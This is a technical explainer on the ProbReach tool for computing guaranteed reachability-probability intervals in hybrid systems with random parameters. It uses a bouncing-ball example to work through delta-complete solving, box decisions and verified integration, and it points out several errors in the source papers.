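# ProbReach: guaranteed reachability probabilities for hybrid systems with random parameters

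## The problem: hybrid systems whose parameters are random

ProbReach is a program that computes the probability that a hybrid system reaches a given set of states. A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switches, and in the systems ProbReach handles, some of the parameters are random. Fedor Shmarov and Paolo Zuliani wrote the program at Newcastle University. The user supplies a model (differential equations, rules for switching between them, and distributions for the random parameters), and ProbReach returns an interval for the probability. In its formal mode, the interval is guaranteed to contain the exact probability for that model, provided the solver is correct. Its statistical mode takes less computation but gets the interval by sampling, so the interval contains the probability only with a stated confidence.

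Shmarov and Zuliani set out the core of the method in two papers from 2014. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* develops the theory, and *ProbReach*, which appeared at the HSCC conference in 2015, presents the tool. In 2016 they added Monte Carlo methods for models on which the formal computation takes too long. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, Smolka, Zuliani and colleagues, 2017) uses the technique to search for insulin controllers that keep the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes within healthy ranges. Shmarov's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Bounded Reachability for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2018), is the fullest account of all this work. A later survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021),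 labels ProbReach a statistical model checking tool. That label covers only the Monte Carlo methods, though the survey also describes the formal computation, which gives an interval of chosen width that contains the exact probability.

### Modes, jumps and a bouncing ball

A hybrid system switches between modes, each with its own set of differential equations. The system jumps from one mode to another when some condition holds, and the jump may reset variables. For example, a thermostat has a cooling mode and a heating mode. It jumps to heating when the room falls to 18 degrees and back to cooling when the room reaches 22. Some models also have invariants, which are conditions that must hold for as long as the system stays in a mode.

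The running example in Shmarov's thesis is smaller still, with one mode and one jump. A ball leaves the point (0, 0) with speed v0, at an angle alpha to the ground. In flight, its horizontal distance grows at the rate v0 cos(alpha) and its height changes at the rate v0 sin(alpha) − 9.8t. When the height returns to zero, the ball bounces. This bounce is the jump, which leads back into the same mode, multiplies the speed by a factor K between 0.5 and 0.9, and leaves the angle unchanged. The goal is a horizontal distance of at least 100 when the ball lands for the second time.

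For this model, pencil and paper are enough. The first flight lasts 2 v0 sin(alpha)/9.8 and so covers 2 v0² cos(alpha) sin(alpha)/9.8. The second begins at speed K v0, and since the distance grows with the square of the speed, it covers K² times as much. Together:

landing distance = 2 v0² cos(alpha) sin(alpha) (K² + 1) / 9.8

With v0 = 25 and alpha = 0.7854 (45 degrees), a ball that keeps 0.8 of its speed at the bounce lands at about 104.6 and reaches the goal. One that keeps half its speed lands at about 79.7 and falls short. The boundary between the two outcomes is at K ≈ 0.7537. Realistic hybrid systems rarely have such a formula. ProbReach does not use this one, so it provides an independent check on the program's output.

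Reachability is the question of whether some run of the system from a permitted start reaches the goal. The goal is often a set of unsafe states, so the hoped-for answer is no. Bounded reachability, as defined in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014), is limited to runs that make at most a fixed number of jumps and spend at most a fixed time in each mode. ProbReach uses an exact number of jumps, the reachability depth l, and handles reachability within l jumps by joining the formulas for each depth up to l.

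With those limits, the whole question can be written as one finite formula. For the ball at depth l = 1, the formula is true if there are values of v0, alpha and K, and two durations t0 and t1 of at most 10, such that the ball flies for t0 and reaches height zero, its speed is multiplied by K, and it flies for t1 and reaches height zero again at a distance of at least 100. These conditions hold for v0 = 25, alpha = 45 degrees, K = 0.8, t0 ≈ 3.61 and t1 ≈ 2.89, so the formula is true. A model with more modes has a longer formula of the same kind, with one alternative for each sequence of modes that the jumps allow.

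### Why the bounded question is still undecidable

A problem is undecidable when no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. Without a bound on jumps, reachability is undecidable even for hybrid systems in which every variable changes at a constant rate, as Shmarov and Zuliani recall in the theory paper. The bound removes the difficulty of endless runs, but the arithmetic inside the formula is still a difficulty.

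Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any first-order statement about real numbers that uses only polynomials. Nonlinear models often fall outside this result because they or their solutions contain trigonometric functions. With sine, we can define the whole numbers as the values of x where sin(πx) = 0, and then write a formula that is true exactly when a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, which was Hilbert's tenth problem. Shmarov bases the undecidability of bounded reachability on this argument.

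This argument does not yet cover bounded reachability formulas, because picking out all the whole numbers requires a variable that ranges over the entire real line, and every variable in a bounded formula is confined to a finite interval. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) state in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that confining the variables does not by itself make the problem decidable. Computing with digits gives an intuition for this, though not a proof. A program can approximate the best landing distance of a ball to any number of decimal places. But if the true value is exactly 100, the approximations stay around 100 forever, and the program can never rule out that the ball falls short by some amount smaller than its current error.

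### Relaxing the formula by delta

The solution is to relax the formula slightly, giving up exact answers only in borderline cases. The delta-weakening of a formula is the result of writing each of its inequalities as "some expression is at least 0" (or "greater than 0") and replacing each of these 0s with −delta, where delta is a small positive number. This also works for equations, because x = 0 is equivalent to −|x| ≥ 0, which weakens to |x| ≤ delta.

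Gao, Kong and colleagues illustrate this weakening with a bouncing ball subject to air drag. In the weakened system, the ball may bounce when its height is within delta of zero. Its speed after the bounce may differ from the prescribed value by up to delta, and its path may differ from the true solution by up to delta. Every run of the original system is also a run of the weakened one, so if the weakened system cannot reach the weakened goal, the original system cannot reach the original goal.

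A delta-complete decision procedure is an algorithm that takes a formula with bounded variables and a delta, and returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": the formula is false.
- "delta-sat": the delta-weakening of the formula is true.

When the formula is false and its weakening is true, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. Gao, Avigad and Clarke proved that such an algorithm exists for every positive rational delta and for any functions that a computer can approximate to arbitrary precision. These functions include sine, the exponential function and the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, whose right-hand side changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the state.

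This sketch restates the proof for the weakening. It turns the formula into a single number by replacing each "and" with a minimum, each "or" with a maximum, each "there is an x in this interval" with a maximum over the interval, and each "for all x" with a minimum. Leaving aside the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities, the formula is true when the number is at least 0, and its weakening is true when the number is at least −delta. The algorithm computes the number with an error below delta/4 and compares the result with −delta/2, so it never has to distinguish zero from numbers very close to it. If the result is at least −delta/2, the number itself exceeds −delta, so "delta-sat" is correct. If the result is lower, the number is negative, so "unsat" is correct.

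Suppose the ball is launched at speed 25 and an angle of 60 degrees, and we ask whether any K up to 0.9 lets it reach 100. By the closed form, the farthest it can get is about 99.97, so the answer is no. With delta = 0.1, the weakened goal is 99.9, which the ball can reach, so a solver may correctly return "delta-sat". With delta = 0.01, the weakened goal is 99.99, which the ball cannot reach, so "unsat" is the only correct answer.

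That first "delta-sat" is a false alarm. "Unsat" can be trusted, but "delta-sat" may mean either that the system reaches the goal or that it only comes close, and the whole method has to account for this asymmetry. A smaller delta removes some false alarms but can take more computation. Shmarov notes that in the worst case a solver has to examine on the order of (1/delta)^n boxes for n variables. There is also no general test for whether a formula is free of borderline cases at a given delta before solving it. Gao, Avigad and Clarke show that this property is undecidable for any class of formulas whose truth is undecidable.

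Gao, Kong and colleagues give a good reason to accept false alarms when the verdict on safety is yes or no. Physical systems are always subject to small disturbances, so an engineer should treat a system as unsafe if a disturbance of some reasonable size delta would make it unsafe. The group built the tool dReach on this basis, on top of the solver dReal, and the first version of ProbReach ran dReach to get its answers.

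Counting every "delta-sat" answer as a case that reaches the goal gives only an upper bound on the probability, with an unknown error. A lower bound needs proof that certain parameter values reach the goal, which "delta-sat" never provides. ProbReach therefore gives the solver a second formula, built so that "unsat" means every value in a box of parameters reaches the goal.

### Random parameters and the probability integral

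So far v0, alpha and K have been numbers in a permitted range. ProbReach distinguishes two kinds of parameter. A random parameter gets its value at the start of a run from a known distribution, which may be continuous (such as a normal distribution) or discrete. A nondeterministic parameter can have any value in a known set, with no distribution specified. Both kinds stay constant throughout the run.

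Because the random parameters stay constant, the model cannot include noise that acts during the run, such as gusts that buffet the ball in mid-air. Modellers describe such noise with stochastic differential equations. The model also cannot include jumps whose probabilities depend on the current state, such as a ball that is more likely to burst on landing the faster it moves. Shmarov and Zuliani listed both as future work in the theory paper. The model can include a disturbance only if finitely many numbers, fixed in advance, describe it. This still allows useful applications such as the 2017 insulin study, where the random disturbances are meals, which random parameters can represent.

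What the restriction buys is a clean formulation. If at most one jump is possible at any moment, as the theory paper assumes, then the parameter values settle the entire run, and all the chance in the model sits in the draw at the start. Call the set of parameter values for which the system reaches the goal at depth l the goal set, G. When every parameter is random, the probability of reaching the goal is the probability that the draw lands in G:

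Pr = ∫_G dP

Here P is the probability measure of the random parameters. Shmarov assumes that they are independent, so P is the product of their individual distributions. He also proves that formulas of this logic define Borel sets, which makes the integral well defined. The tool paper writes the same quantity as the integral of an indicator function, which equals 1 for parameter values that lead to the goal and 0 for the others. If the model also has nondeterministic parameters, each choice of their values gives a different slice of G to integrate over, so the answer is generally a range of probabilities.

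Integrating a known density over a known region is a standard task, and some methods for it guarantee error bounds, but here the region is unknown. Shmarov and Zuliani point out that those methods need an explicit expression for the integrand, while the indicator function of a hybrid system depends on numerical solutions of differential equations and on the jumps between them. Information about G comes only from a solver, and only one of the solver's two possible answers can be trusted.

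For the ball, G is known, and the thesis turns the example into a probabilistic one. The speed v0 becomes normal with mean 25 and standard deviation 3. The angle is 45 degrees with probability 0.9, 60 degrees with probability 0.09 and 30 degrees with probability 0.01. K stays nondeterministic, between 0.5 and 0.9. Solving the closed form for the speed shows that the ball reaches the goal when

v0 ≥ √( 980 / ( sin(2 alpha) (K² + 1) ) )

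When K = 0.5, the ball needs a speed of at least 28 at 45 degrees. This is one standard deviation above the mean, so the probability is 0.159. At 30 and at 60 degrees the ball needs a speed of at least about 30.1, which has probability 0.045. Weighting these probabilities by those of the angles gives an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 0.045, or about 0.147. The same calculation for K = 0.9 gives about 0.696. A probability enclosure computed for K = 0.5 is wrong if it does not contain the overall probability for that K.

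## Deciding a whole box of parameter values

The goal set G rarely has a formula, so ProbReach divides the parameter space into boxes and determines, for as many boxes as it can, whether each one lies inside G or outside it. A box is a product of intervals, one for each continuous parameter, with every discrete parameter fixed at one of its values. If we fix the ball's speed at 25 and its angle at 0.7854 (45 degrees), only K can vary, and a box is an interval of K.

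Simulation cannot decide a box because each run tests only one of the box's infinitely many values, but a solver can because the formula it works on includes "there is a K in this interval."

### Two formulas, four answers

The obvious formula to check is "every value in the box reaches the goal". But a "delta-sat" answer would not prove it, since only "unsat" can be trusted. So to establish a fact about a box, we have to write down its denial and hope that the solver refutes it. Shmarov and Zuliani therefore use two formulas for each box, which we can call Reach and Miss:

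- Reach: some value in the box reaches the goal at depth l.
- Miss: some value in the box does not reach the goal at depth l.

There are four possible answers:

- "Unsat" for Reach: no value in the box reaches the goal, so the box lies outside the goal set.
- "Delta-sat" for Reach: some value reaches the goal or comes within delta of doing so. This does not settle where the box lies.
- "Unsat" for Miss: every value in the box reaches the goal, so the box lies inside the goal set.
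- "Delta-sat" for Miss: some value misses the goal or comes within delta of missing it. Again, this settles nothing.

A correct solver never answers "unsat" to both, because any value in the box either reaches the goal or misses it.

ProbReach does this with a procedure called evaluate, which first runs the solver on Reach. If the solver returns "unsat", evaluate also returns *unsat*. Otherwise, evaluate runs the solver on Miss. It returns *sat* if the solver returns "unsat" for Miss, and *undet* (undetermined) if not.

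The thesis gives three boxes for the ball, with delta = 0.001. The landing distances in this table come from the closed form:

| K | Landing distance | Reach | Miss | evaluate returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 79.7 to 86.7 | "unsat" | not needed | *unsat* |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 104.6 to 115.4 | "delta-sat" | "unsat" | *sat* |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 95.0 to 104.6 | "delta-sat" | "delta-sat" | *undet* |

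The last box contains the threshold of K ≈ 0.754, so it has values of both kinds, and *undet* is the only correct outcome.

### Why Miss is hard to check

For the ball, Reach has this form:

∃K ∃t0 ∃t1: the ball lands after time t0, bounces, and lands again after a further time t1, at a distance of at least 100

Miss is true when there is a K for which no choice of times works:

∃K ∀t0 ∀t1: the ball does not land at t0, or does not land at t1 after the bounce, or lands there at a distance below 100

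At depth l the system passes through l + 1 modes, so Miss has l + 1 time variables bound by "for all". As of January 2018, Shmarov knew of no publicly available solver that could handle arbitrary mixtures of "there is" and "for all". The two solvers that ProbReach uses, dReal and iSAT-ODE, supported "for all" over time only as a mode invariant.

Miss needs more than that once there is a jump. The second flight begins where the first one ended, so if t0 ranges over all times, there is a family of possible second flights, and the formula covers every moment of each one. The solvers can check Miss directly only at depth 0, where there is a single mode.

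In the theory and tool papers, Shmarov and Zuliani handled this by keeping the "for all" only in the last mode. Their version of Miss is true if some value in the box takes the system through all its jumps and then keeps it outside the goal until the next jump or the time limit. The user wrote the complement of the goal into the model file by hand, as in the tool paper's thermostat example.

If the system never makes the required jumps for some parameter value, that value also misses the goal, but it does not make this version of Miss true. Suppose the ball is launched at 45 degrees, with K = 0.9 and a speed anywhere from 60 to 80. Above about 69.3, the first flight lasts longer than the 10 seconds allowed in a mode, so the ball does not bounce in time and misses the goal under the bounded definition. At every lower speed in the box, the ball bounces and lands far beyond 100. This version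 of Miss is therefore false, and an "unsat" would wrongly place the whole box inside the goal set. The formula is reliable only when every value in the box takes the system to its last mode.

### One formula for each step

The thesis replaces Miss with a set of formulas that each cover one step, and these also close the gap. Take a path, which is a sequence of l + 1 modes connected by jumps, and number its modes from 0 to l. For each mode j there is a formula:

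fail_j: ∃t0 … ∃t(j−1) ∀tj: the system makes its first j jumps after these times, and at no time tj in mode j does the condition for the next jump hold

In the last mode, the goal replaces the next jump. Each formula has only one "for all", at the end, so the solvers can process it.

At depth 1, the ball has a single path, which goes through the same mode twice, so it has two of these formulas. The formula fail_0 is true if the ball never lands within 10 seconds of its launch. The formula fail_1 is true if the ball can bounce at some moment after which it is never on the ground at a distance of 100 or more.

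If every fail formula is false for a given parameter value, the system reaches the goal for that value. Because fail_0 is false, the first jump is possible at some moment. Because fail_1 is false, the second jump also becomes possible at some moment, no matter when the system made the first. The same argument applies to each later mode until the last, where the goal condition holds at some moment because fail_l is false.

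Shmarov calls the resulting procedure compute. It is the same as evaluate except that it replaces Miss with the formula "for some value in the box, at least one step fails on every path". If the solver returns "unsat", every value in the box has a path on which no step fails, and the box lies inside the goal set.

As described, both procedures need at most two solver calls per box, but in practice ProbReach generates the fail formulas for dReal one at a time, as needed. Shmarov counts up to l + 1 formulas per box (Reach and l fail formulas), but his definitions give a fail formula for each of the l + 1 modes, which makes the maximum l + 2.

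By that count, the ball example needs at most three solver calls per box. The box from 0.5 to 0.6 takes one call, because "unsat" for Reach decides the box. The box from 0.8 to 0.9 takes three, because the solver must refute both fail_0 and fail_1. The box from 0.7 to 0.8 also takes three if the solver checks fail_0 first. The solver can refute fail_0, because the ball always lands after about 3.6 seconds, but not fail_1, because a ball with K = 0.7 falls short.

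Greater depth also makes each solver call slower, because the formulas have a time variable for each mode as well as the parameters. Shmarov found that iSAT-ODE is sometimes faster on true formulas and dReal on false ones, which is why ProbReach supports both solvers.

### When a jump can happen at more than one moment

If none of the fail formulas is true, the system reaches the goal, but it may also reach the goal when one of them is true. Reach is true if at least one choice of jump times leads to the goal, and fail_j is true if at least one does not, so both can be true for the same parameter value when several jump times are possible.

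Shmarov shows this by slightly changing the ball model. In the original model, the ball bounces when its height is zero and the time is greater than zero. Without the condition on time, the ball may also bounce at launch, when it is still on the ground. If a ball with K = 0.8 bounces at launch, it loses a fifth of its speed, makes a single flight, and lands at about 40.8, which makes fail_1 true. The same ball can also bounce after 3.6 seconds and land at 104.6, so it reaches the goal. For the box from 0.8 to 0.9, evaluate would return *sat*, but compute returns *undet*.

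Neither splitting the box nor using a smaller delta helps here, because fail_1 is true for every K in the model's range. For this version of the ball, compute therefore cannot place any box inside the goal set.

This never produces a wrong answer. When compute returns *sat*, every value in the box reaches the goal. It returns *unsat* for the same boxes as evaluate, because both procedures use the same Reach formula. The only loss is in completeness, because compute returns *undet* for some boxes that lie inside the goal set.

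The two procedures agree when every jump is deterministic. Shmarov defines a jump as deterministic if, for any starting state in the mode and any parameter values, the jump condition holds at most once within the time limit. Each jump then has only one possible time, so if one choice of jump times leads to the goal, no other choice can fail. The theory paper instead assumes that at most one jump is possible at any moment, which still allows the same jump to be possible at several moments.

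Shmarov states the agreement in terms of what the two procedures return, but his proof assumes that the solver always returns "unsat" for a false formula, which ignores false alarms. The proof therefore shows only that the formulas are equivalent, and a solver could still raise a false alarm on one but not the other.

For the original ball, the condition t > 0 makes the bounce deterministic. Weakening changes this condition to t > −delta, which is true at t = 0 and so no longer rules out an immediate bounce. Shmarov's model file for ProbReach instead requires a time greater than 0.001, which still rules out the immediate bounce after weakening if delta is small enough.

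The other restriction on compute is that the model must have no invariants. An invariant requires a condition to hold throughout a mode, so its negation says that the condition fails at some moment. This brings back the mixture of "for all" and "there is" that the solvers cannot process. Shmarov notes that this can be avoided by checking separately that the system cannot violate the invariant in any mode along the path, which takes up to l additional reachability formulas.

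Removing an invariant can also make a jump nondeterministic. The thermostat in the tool paper has a cooling mode with the invariant x ≥ 18 and a jump to heating when x ≤ 18, so it can jump only at exactly 18 degrees. Without the invariant, the room can keep cooling and the jump can happen at any later moment. To keep the jump deterministic, the modeller has to write its condition as x = 18.

### Why a box stays undecided

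An *undet* usually has one of two causes. The first is a mixed box, which contains both values that reach the goal and values that miss it. Reach and Miss are both true for such a box, so "delta-sat" is the right answer to both at any delta. The remedy is to split the box. If we split the interval from 0.7 to 0.8 in half, the lower half, from 0.7 to 0.75, lies outside the goal set, and the upper half, from 0.75 to 0.8, is still mixed. Each further split leaves a single mixed interval around the threshold, half as long as the one before.

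The other common cause is a false alarm, where the whole box lies on one side of the boundary but so close to it that the weakened formula is true. A smaller delta fixes this.

Both causes appear in a run from the thesis, in which ProbReach split the range of K until the undecided intervals were shorter than 0.00001. With delta = 0.001, two neighbouring intervals remained undecided:

- 0.753649902 to 0.753656006
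- 0.753656006 to 0.753662109

The threshold is at about 0.753657747, so the upper interval is mixed and the lower one lies entirely outside the goal set. According to the closed form, the ball that travels farthest in the lower interval lands about 0.00017 short of 100, a shortfall well below a delta of 0.001. When Shmarov reduced delta to 0.000001, ProbReach placed the lower interval outside the goal set, leaving only the mixed one undecided.

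The cause cannot be determined from the outcome *undet* alone. When ProbReach splits a box of random parameters, it also reduces delta in proportion to the box's shortest side, so it applies both remedies together. Reducing delta cannot undo earlier progress because, as Shmarov and Zuliani show in the theory paper, a formula that is false after weakening by some delta is also false after weakening by any smaller one.

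The theory paper also claims that every undecided interval contains a smaller interval that can be decided using some delta. The thesis adds the condition that the formulas must be robust. A formula is robust if, for some positive delta, it is true whenever its delta-weakening is true, so a robust formula that is false must be false by some margin.

Shmarov gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A system has no jumps and one parameter p between −1 and 1, and it reaches the goal if −pt > 0 at some time t between 0 and 1. This happens exactly when p is negative. Every other p misses the goal by a margin of zero, because −pt = 0 at t = 0. The weakened condition, −pt > −delta, is therefore true at t = 0 for any positive delta. As a result, the solver may return "delta-sat" for Reach on any box of non-negative p, and half of the parameter range can stay undecided forever.

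Jump conditions that are equations cause a similar problem in the fail formulas. The ball bounces when its height is 0, so fail_0 contains the condition |height| > 0. Weakening turns this into |height| > −delta, which is always true. The definition of delta-completeness therefore allows a solver to return "delta-sat" for fail_0 on every box, in which case ProbReach would never place a box inside the goal set. In Shmarov's run, ProbReach placed every interval from 0.753662109 up to 0.9 inside it, so the solver did better than the definition requires. For models like this one, the number of boxes ProbReach can place inside the goal set depends on the solver's behavior, but any box ProbReach places there does belong there if the solver is correct.

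## From decided boxes to a guaranteed probability interval

ProbReach encloses the reachability probability in an interval that starts as [0, 1]. When it finds that a box lies inside the goal set, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound, and when it finds that a box lies outside, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. It then splits the undecided boxes and checks the smaller ones. If every parameter is random, there is one exact probability, and the two bounds approach it.

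Before this, ProbReach has to cut off distributions that extend to infinity, because the solver accepts only bounded ranges. It also has to compute the probability of each box with a known limit on the error. Otherwise, numerical error could push one of the bounds past the true value.

### Cutting off the tails

A normal distribution has no largest or smallest value. ProbReach replaces its range with a finite interval [a, b] that contains almost all of the probability. To decide how much it can leave out, it divides the requested width, epsilon, into t × epsilon for the tails and (1 − t) × epsilon for everything else, where t is a number between 0 and 1. In the theory paper, Shmarov and Zuliani state the condition on a and b as a formula for the solver (their formula 21):

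∃a ∃b: dF/dx = f(x), F(a) = 0 and F(b) ≥ 1 − t × epsilon

Here f is the density and F is the probability accumulated from a, so F(b) is the probability of the interval [a, b]. The formula confines a and b to finite search ranges. If the solver returns "unsat", ProbReach widens these ranges and runs the solver again.

In the tool paper, Shmarov and Zuliani print a different condition, which requires only that the integral of f from a to b exceed (1 − t) × epsilon. This looks like a misprint. With epsilon = 0.001 and t = 0.5, an interval containing just over 0.05% of the probability would satisfy the condition, with nearly all the rest in the tails. The explanation that follows in the same paper allows at most t × epsilon in the tails, which agrees with formula 21 and with the condition printed in their 2015 summary of their work.

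In the thesis, Shmarov does this step without the solver, by widening the interval until its computed probability is at least 1 − kappa, where kappa is a chosen number smaller than epsilon. For the ball's speed, which has mean 25 and standard deviation 3, a kappa of 0.0001 gives an interval from about 13.3 to 36.7.

ProbReach never tests the speeds in the tails, so the enclosure has to allow for none or all of them reaching the goal. The upper bound starts at 1 and ProbReach never subtracts the probability of the tails, so the bound already includes it. The pseudo-code in the 2014 and 2015 papers also adds this probability to the upper bound, which counts it twice. The enclosure is still correct, but slightly wider than necessary.

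### Integrating a density with a known error

For a single continuous parameter, the probability of a box from c to d is the integral of the density f between those points. ProbReach computes it with Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola through the values of f at the two ends and the midpoint. The rule has an exact error term:

∫ f(x) dx from c to d = (d − c)/6 × [f(c) + 4f((c + d)/2) + f(d)] − (d − c)⁵/2880 × f⁽⁴⁾(γ)

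Here f⁽⁴⁾ is the fourth derivative of f, and γ is a point between c and d for which the equation is exact. The theorem behind the equation does not give the value of γ, so ProbReach replaces f⁽⁴⁾(γ) with an interval that contains the fourth derivative at every point between c and d. It also replaces each of the three values of f with a small interval that allows for rounding. Evaluating the equation with these intervals gives an interval that contains the integral.

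For example, the probability that the ball's speed is between 25 and 28 is 0.34134. The main term of Simpson's rule gives 0.34153. Over this range of speeds, the error term lies between −0.00017 and 0.00042. Subtracting the error range from the main term gives an interval from about 0.3411 to 0.3417, which contains the exact value. Splitting the range of speeds in half and adding the two results reduces the interval's width from about 0.0006 to 0.00002, because halving d − c divides its fifth power by 32.

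To reach a given precision, ProbReach keeps halving pieces of the range until the interval computed for each one is narrow enough. The error permitted for a piece is proportional to its length, so a piece that covers a tenth of the range may contribute at most a tenth of the total permitted error. The method requires a density with five continuous derivatives on the range. Normal and exponential densities meet this requirement, as does a uniform density on its own interval, but a triangular density does not, because it has a corner at its peak.

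### The main loop

After these preparations, the algorithm in the thesis starts with a single box that covers the whole truncated range and works in rounds. In each round, it does the following for every box it has not yet decided:

1. It computes an interval [c, d] that contains the probability of the box.
2. It tests the box with the solver, as described in the previous section.
3. If the box is inside the goal set, it adds c to the lower bound. If the box is outside, it subtracts c from the upper bound. If the box is undecided, it halves every side and keeps the pieces for the next round.

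ProbReach uses only c, the lower end of the interval computed for a box's probability. The box's true probability is at least c, so adding c cannot make the lower bound too high, and subtracting c cannot make the upper bound too low. At the end of the round, ProbReach stops if the enclosure is no wider than epsilon.

The 2014 and 2015 versions instead start by running the integration procedure over the whole range, then pass each piece of its partition to the solver as a separate box. This can mean many solver calls in regions that one call could have decided. But Shmarov notes that the solver is often faster on smaller boxes, and he suggests splitting the range in advance until each box's probability is only a small fraction of epsilon. He leaves finding the best compromise between the number of boxes and their size to future work.

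The pseudo-code in the thesis version contains a slip that matters to anyone reimplementing it. The loop also stops when the box of nondeterministic parameters is small enough. For a model without such parameters, the pseudo-code inserts a placeholder box of width zero, which always passes this test, so the loop would end after one round. Shmarov assumes in his proof that the placeholder never passes, and the narrow enclosures he reports show that his program does not stop after one round.

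### One run by hand

For the bouncing ball with K = 0.5 and an angle of 45 degrees (alpha = 0.7854), only the launch speed is random. It must be at least 28, which has probability 0.1587. ProbReach is not given this threshold and gets information about it only through the solver.

Let the truncated range be 10 to 40, which is five standard deviations on each side and leaves less than one millionth of the probability in the tails. The whole range is a mixed box, so the first round decides nothing. If the solver raises no false alarms, the next four rounds go like this:

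| Split at | Interval decided | Position | Its probability | Enclosure | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 to 25 | outside | 0.500 | [0, 0.5] | 25 to 40 |
| 32.5 | 32.5 to 40 | inside | 0.006 | [0.006, 0.5] | 25 to 32.5 |
| 28.75 | 28.75 to 32.5 | inside | 0.099 | [0.106, 0.5] | 25 to 28.75 |
| 26.875 | 25 to 26.875 | outside | 0.234 | [0.106, 0.266] | 26.875 to 28.75 |

Each split produces one decided half and one undecided half, which contains 28, so only one bound moves. After eight splits, the enclosure is about [0.1549, 0.1644]. By then the density hardly changes across the undecided interval, so each further split roughly halves the enclosure's width. After twelve splits the width is about 0.0006, which is small enough for an epsilon of 0.001.

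### What the width consists of

At any moment, the lower bound is the computed probability of the boxes inside the goal set, and the upper bound is 1 minus the computed probability of the boxes outside it. Subtracting one from the other gives:

width = probability of the undecided boxes + probability of the tails + integration error

In the last row of the table, the undecided interval from 26.875 to 28.75 has a probability of 0.160, which is the difference between 0.266 and 0.106. The tails and the integration error are too small to show. In the theory paper, Shmarov and Zuliani derive the same equality for a bounded parameter, which has no tails.

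The enclosure is therefore valid after every step. An undecided box affects only the width, because the lower bound excludes the box's probability and the upper bound includes it. ProbReach writes out the current enclosure whenever a bound changes, and Shmarov and Zuliani point out that a user can set a time limit and still get a correct, if wider, answer. For example, if the question is whether the ball's probability of reaching the goal is below 0.3, the run can stop after four splits.

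The thesis allows kappa for the tails and epsilon − kappa for the integration error, which nominally leaves nothing for the undecided boxes. But the actual integration error is always below its allowance, and the unused part is available for the undecided boxes.

### Several random parameters

With several continuous parameters, a box has several sides. Since the parameters are independent, the probability of the box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Errors grow when we multiply. If ProbReach knows each of n factors to within e, and no factor exceeds 1, the error of the product is largest when every factor is close to 1. To know the product to within E, it is enough that

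E ≥ (1 + e)ⁿ − 1

For small errors, this is close to dividing E equally among the parameters. With three parameters and E = 0.001, each integral needs a precision of about 0.00033. The tails need a similar adjustment to keep a total probability of 1 − kappa, so each of the n truncated ranges must contain a probability of at least the nth root of 1 − kappa.

The loop stays the same, except that halving every side turns one undecided box into 2ⁿ smaller ones.

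Discrete parameters need no integration. In the theory paper, Shmarov and Zuliani fix each combination of discrete values, compute an enclosure for the continuous parameters, and average the enclosures, weighted by the probabilities of the combinations. In the ball example with K = 0.5, suppose all three angles are now possible, with a weight of 0.9 for 45 degrees and the remaining 0.1 shared by the other two. Four splits give [0.106, 0.266] for 45 degrees. For each of the other two angles, the threshold is about 30.1 and four splits give [0.030, 0.106]. The weighted average is about [0.098, 0.250], which contains the exact probability of 0.147. Because the weights add up to 1, the average is no wider than the widest separate enclosure, so it is narrower than epsilon if all of them are.

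A model with only discrete random parameters has nothing to split, so the solver either decides a combination of values or leaves its whole probability undecided. If the speed is fixed at 28 and K at 0.5, a ball launched at exactly 45 degrees lands at exactly 100, which is a borderline case. The solver can rule out the other two angles but may never decide this one, in which case the enclosure would stay at [0, 0.9]. Shmarov and Zuliani say in their 2015 summary that the guarantee on the width does not hold for such models and that ProbReach ignores epsilon when it runs them.

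Shmarov illustrates the guarantee using the ball at K = 0.7, with a random speed and all three angles. He reports the enclosure [0.392681179, 0.393270279] for epsilon = 0.001 and [0.392956194, 0.392963577] for epsilon = 0.00001. Each is narrower than its epsilon. He writes that both contain the exact probability, 0.392964374, but only the wider one does. The narrower one ends about 0.0000008 below the exact value. Evaluating the closed form again gives the same exact value to seven decimal places, so the error is in the enclosure. It could be a misprint or a fault in the program, and the printed figures do not show which. The proof of correctness covers the algorithm, but each output also depends on the code that handles the tails, the integration and the solver calls.

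### Can the enclosure reach any width?

Shmarov and Zuliani claim in the theory paper that, for systems without nondeterministic parameters, the algorithm returns an enclosure no wider than epsilon for any positive rational epsilon up to 1. ProbReach can make the tails and the integration error arbitrarily small, so the claim depends on whether the probability of the undecided boxes shrinks to zero.

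Shmarov and Zuliani claim that every undecided interval contains a smaller one that the solver can decide. They conclude that the undecided part keeps shrinking and that its probability tends to zero. But a set can keep shrinking without its size tending to zero. For example, suppose we remove a piece of length 1/4 from the middle of the interval from 0 to 1, then a piece of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining part, then a piece of length 1/64 from the middle of each part that is left, and so on. Every remaining part loses a piece in every round, but the removed pieces add up to only 1/2, so the remaining length never falls below 1/2.

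A simpler problem is that the smaller, decidable interval may not exist. Suppose a tank is 1 metre deep and the inflow would raise the water to p metres, where p is random and uniform between 0 and 2. Any excess overflows, so the final level is the smaller of p and 1. The goal is a level of at least 1, which has probability 1/2. For every p above 1, the level is exactly 1, so the goal condition holds with equality.

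The solver can rule out values of p below 1, which brings the upper bound down towards 0.5. To raise the lower bound, it has to refute the formula "for some p in this box, the level is below 1". For boxes above 1, that formula is false, but its delta-weakening is true for every positive delta, because a level of exactly 1 is below 1 + delta. If the solver always returns "delta-sat", the lower bound stays at 0 and the interval is never narrower than 0.5, however often ProbReach splits the boxes.

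The trouble comes from the formula, not the tank. If the modeller writes the goal as p ≥ 1, the probability is the same, but p = 1 is the only borderline case, so we can make the enclosure as narrow as we like.

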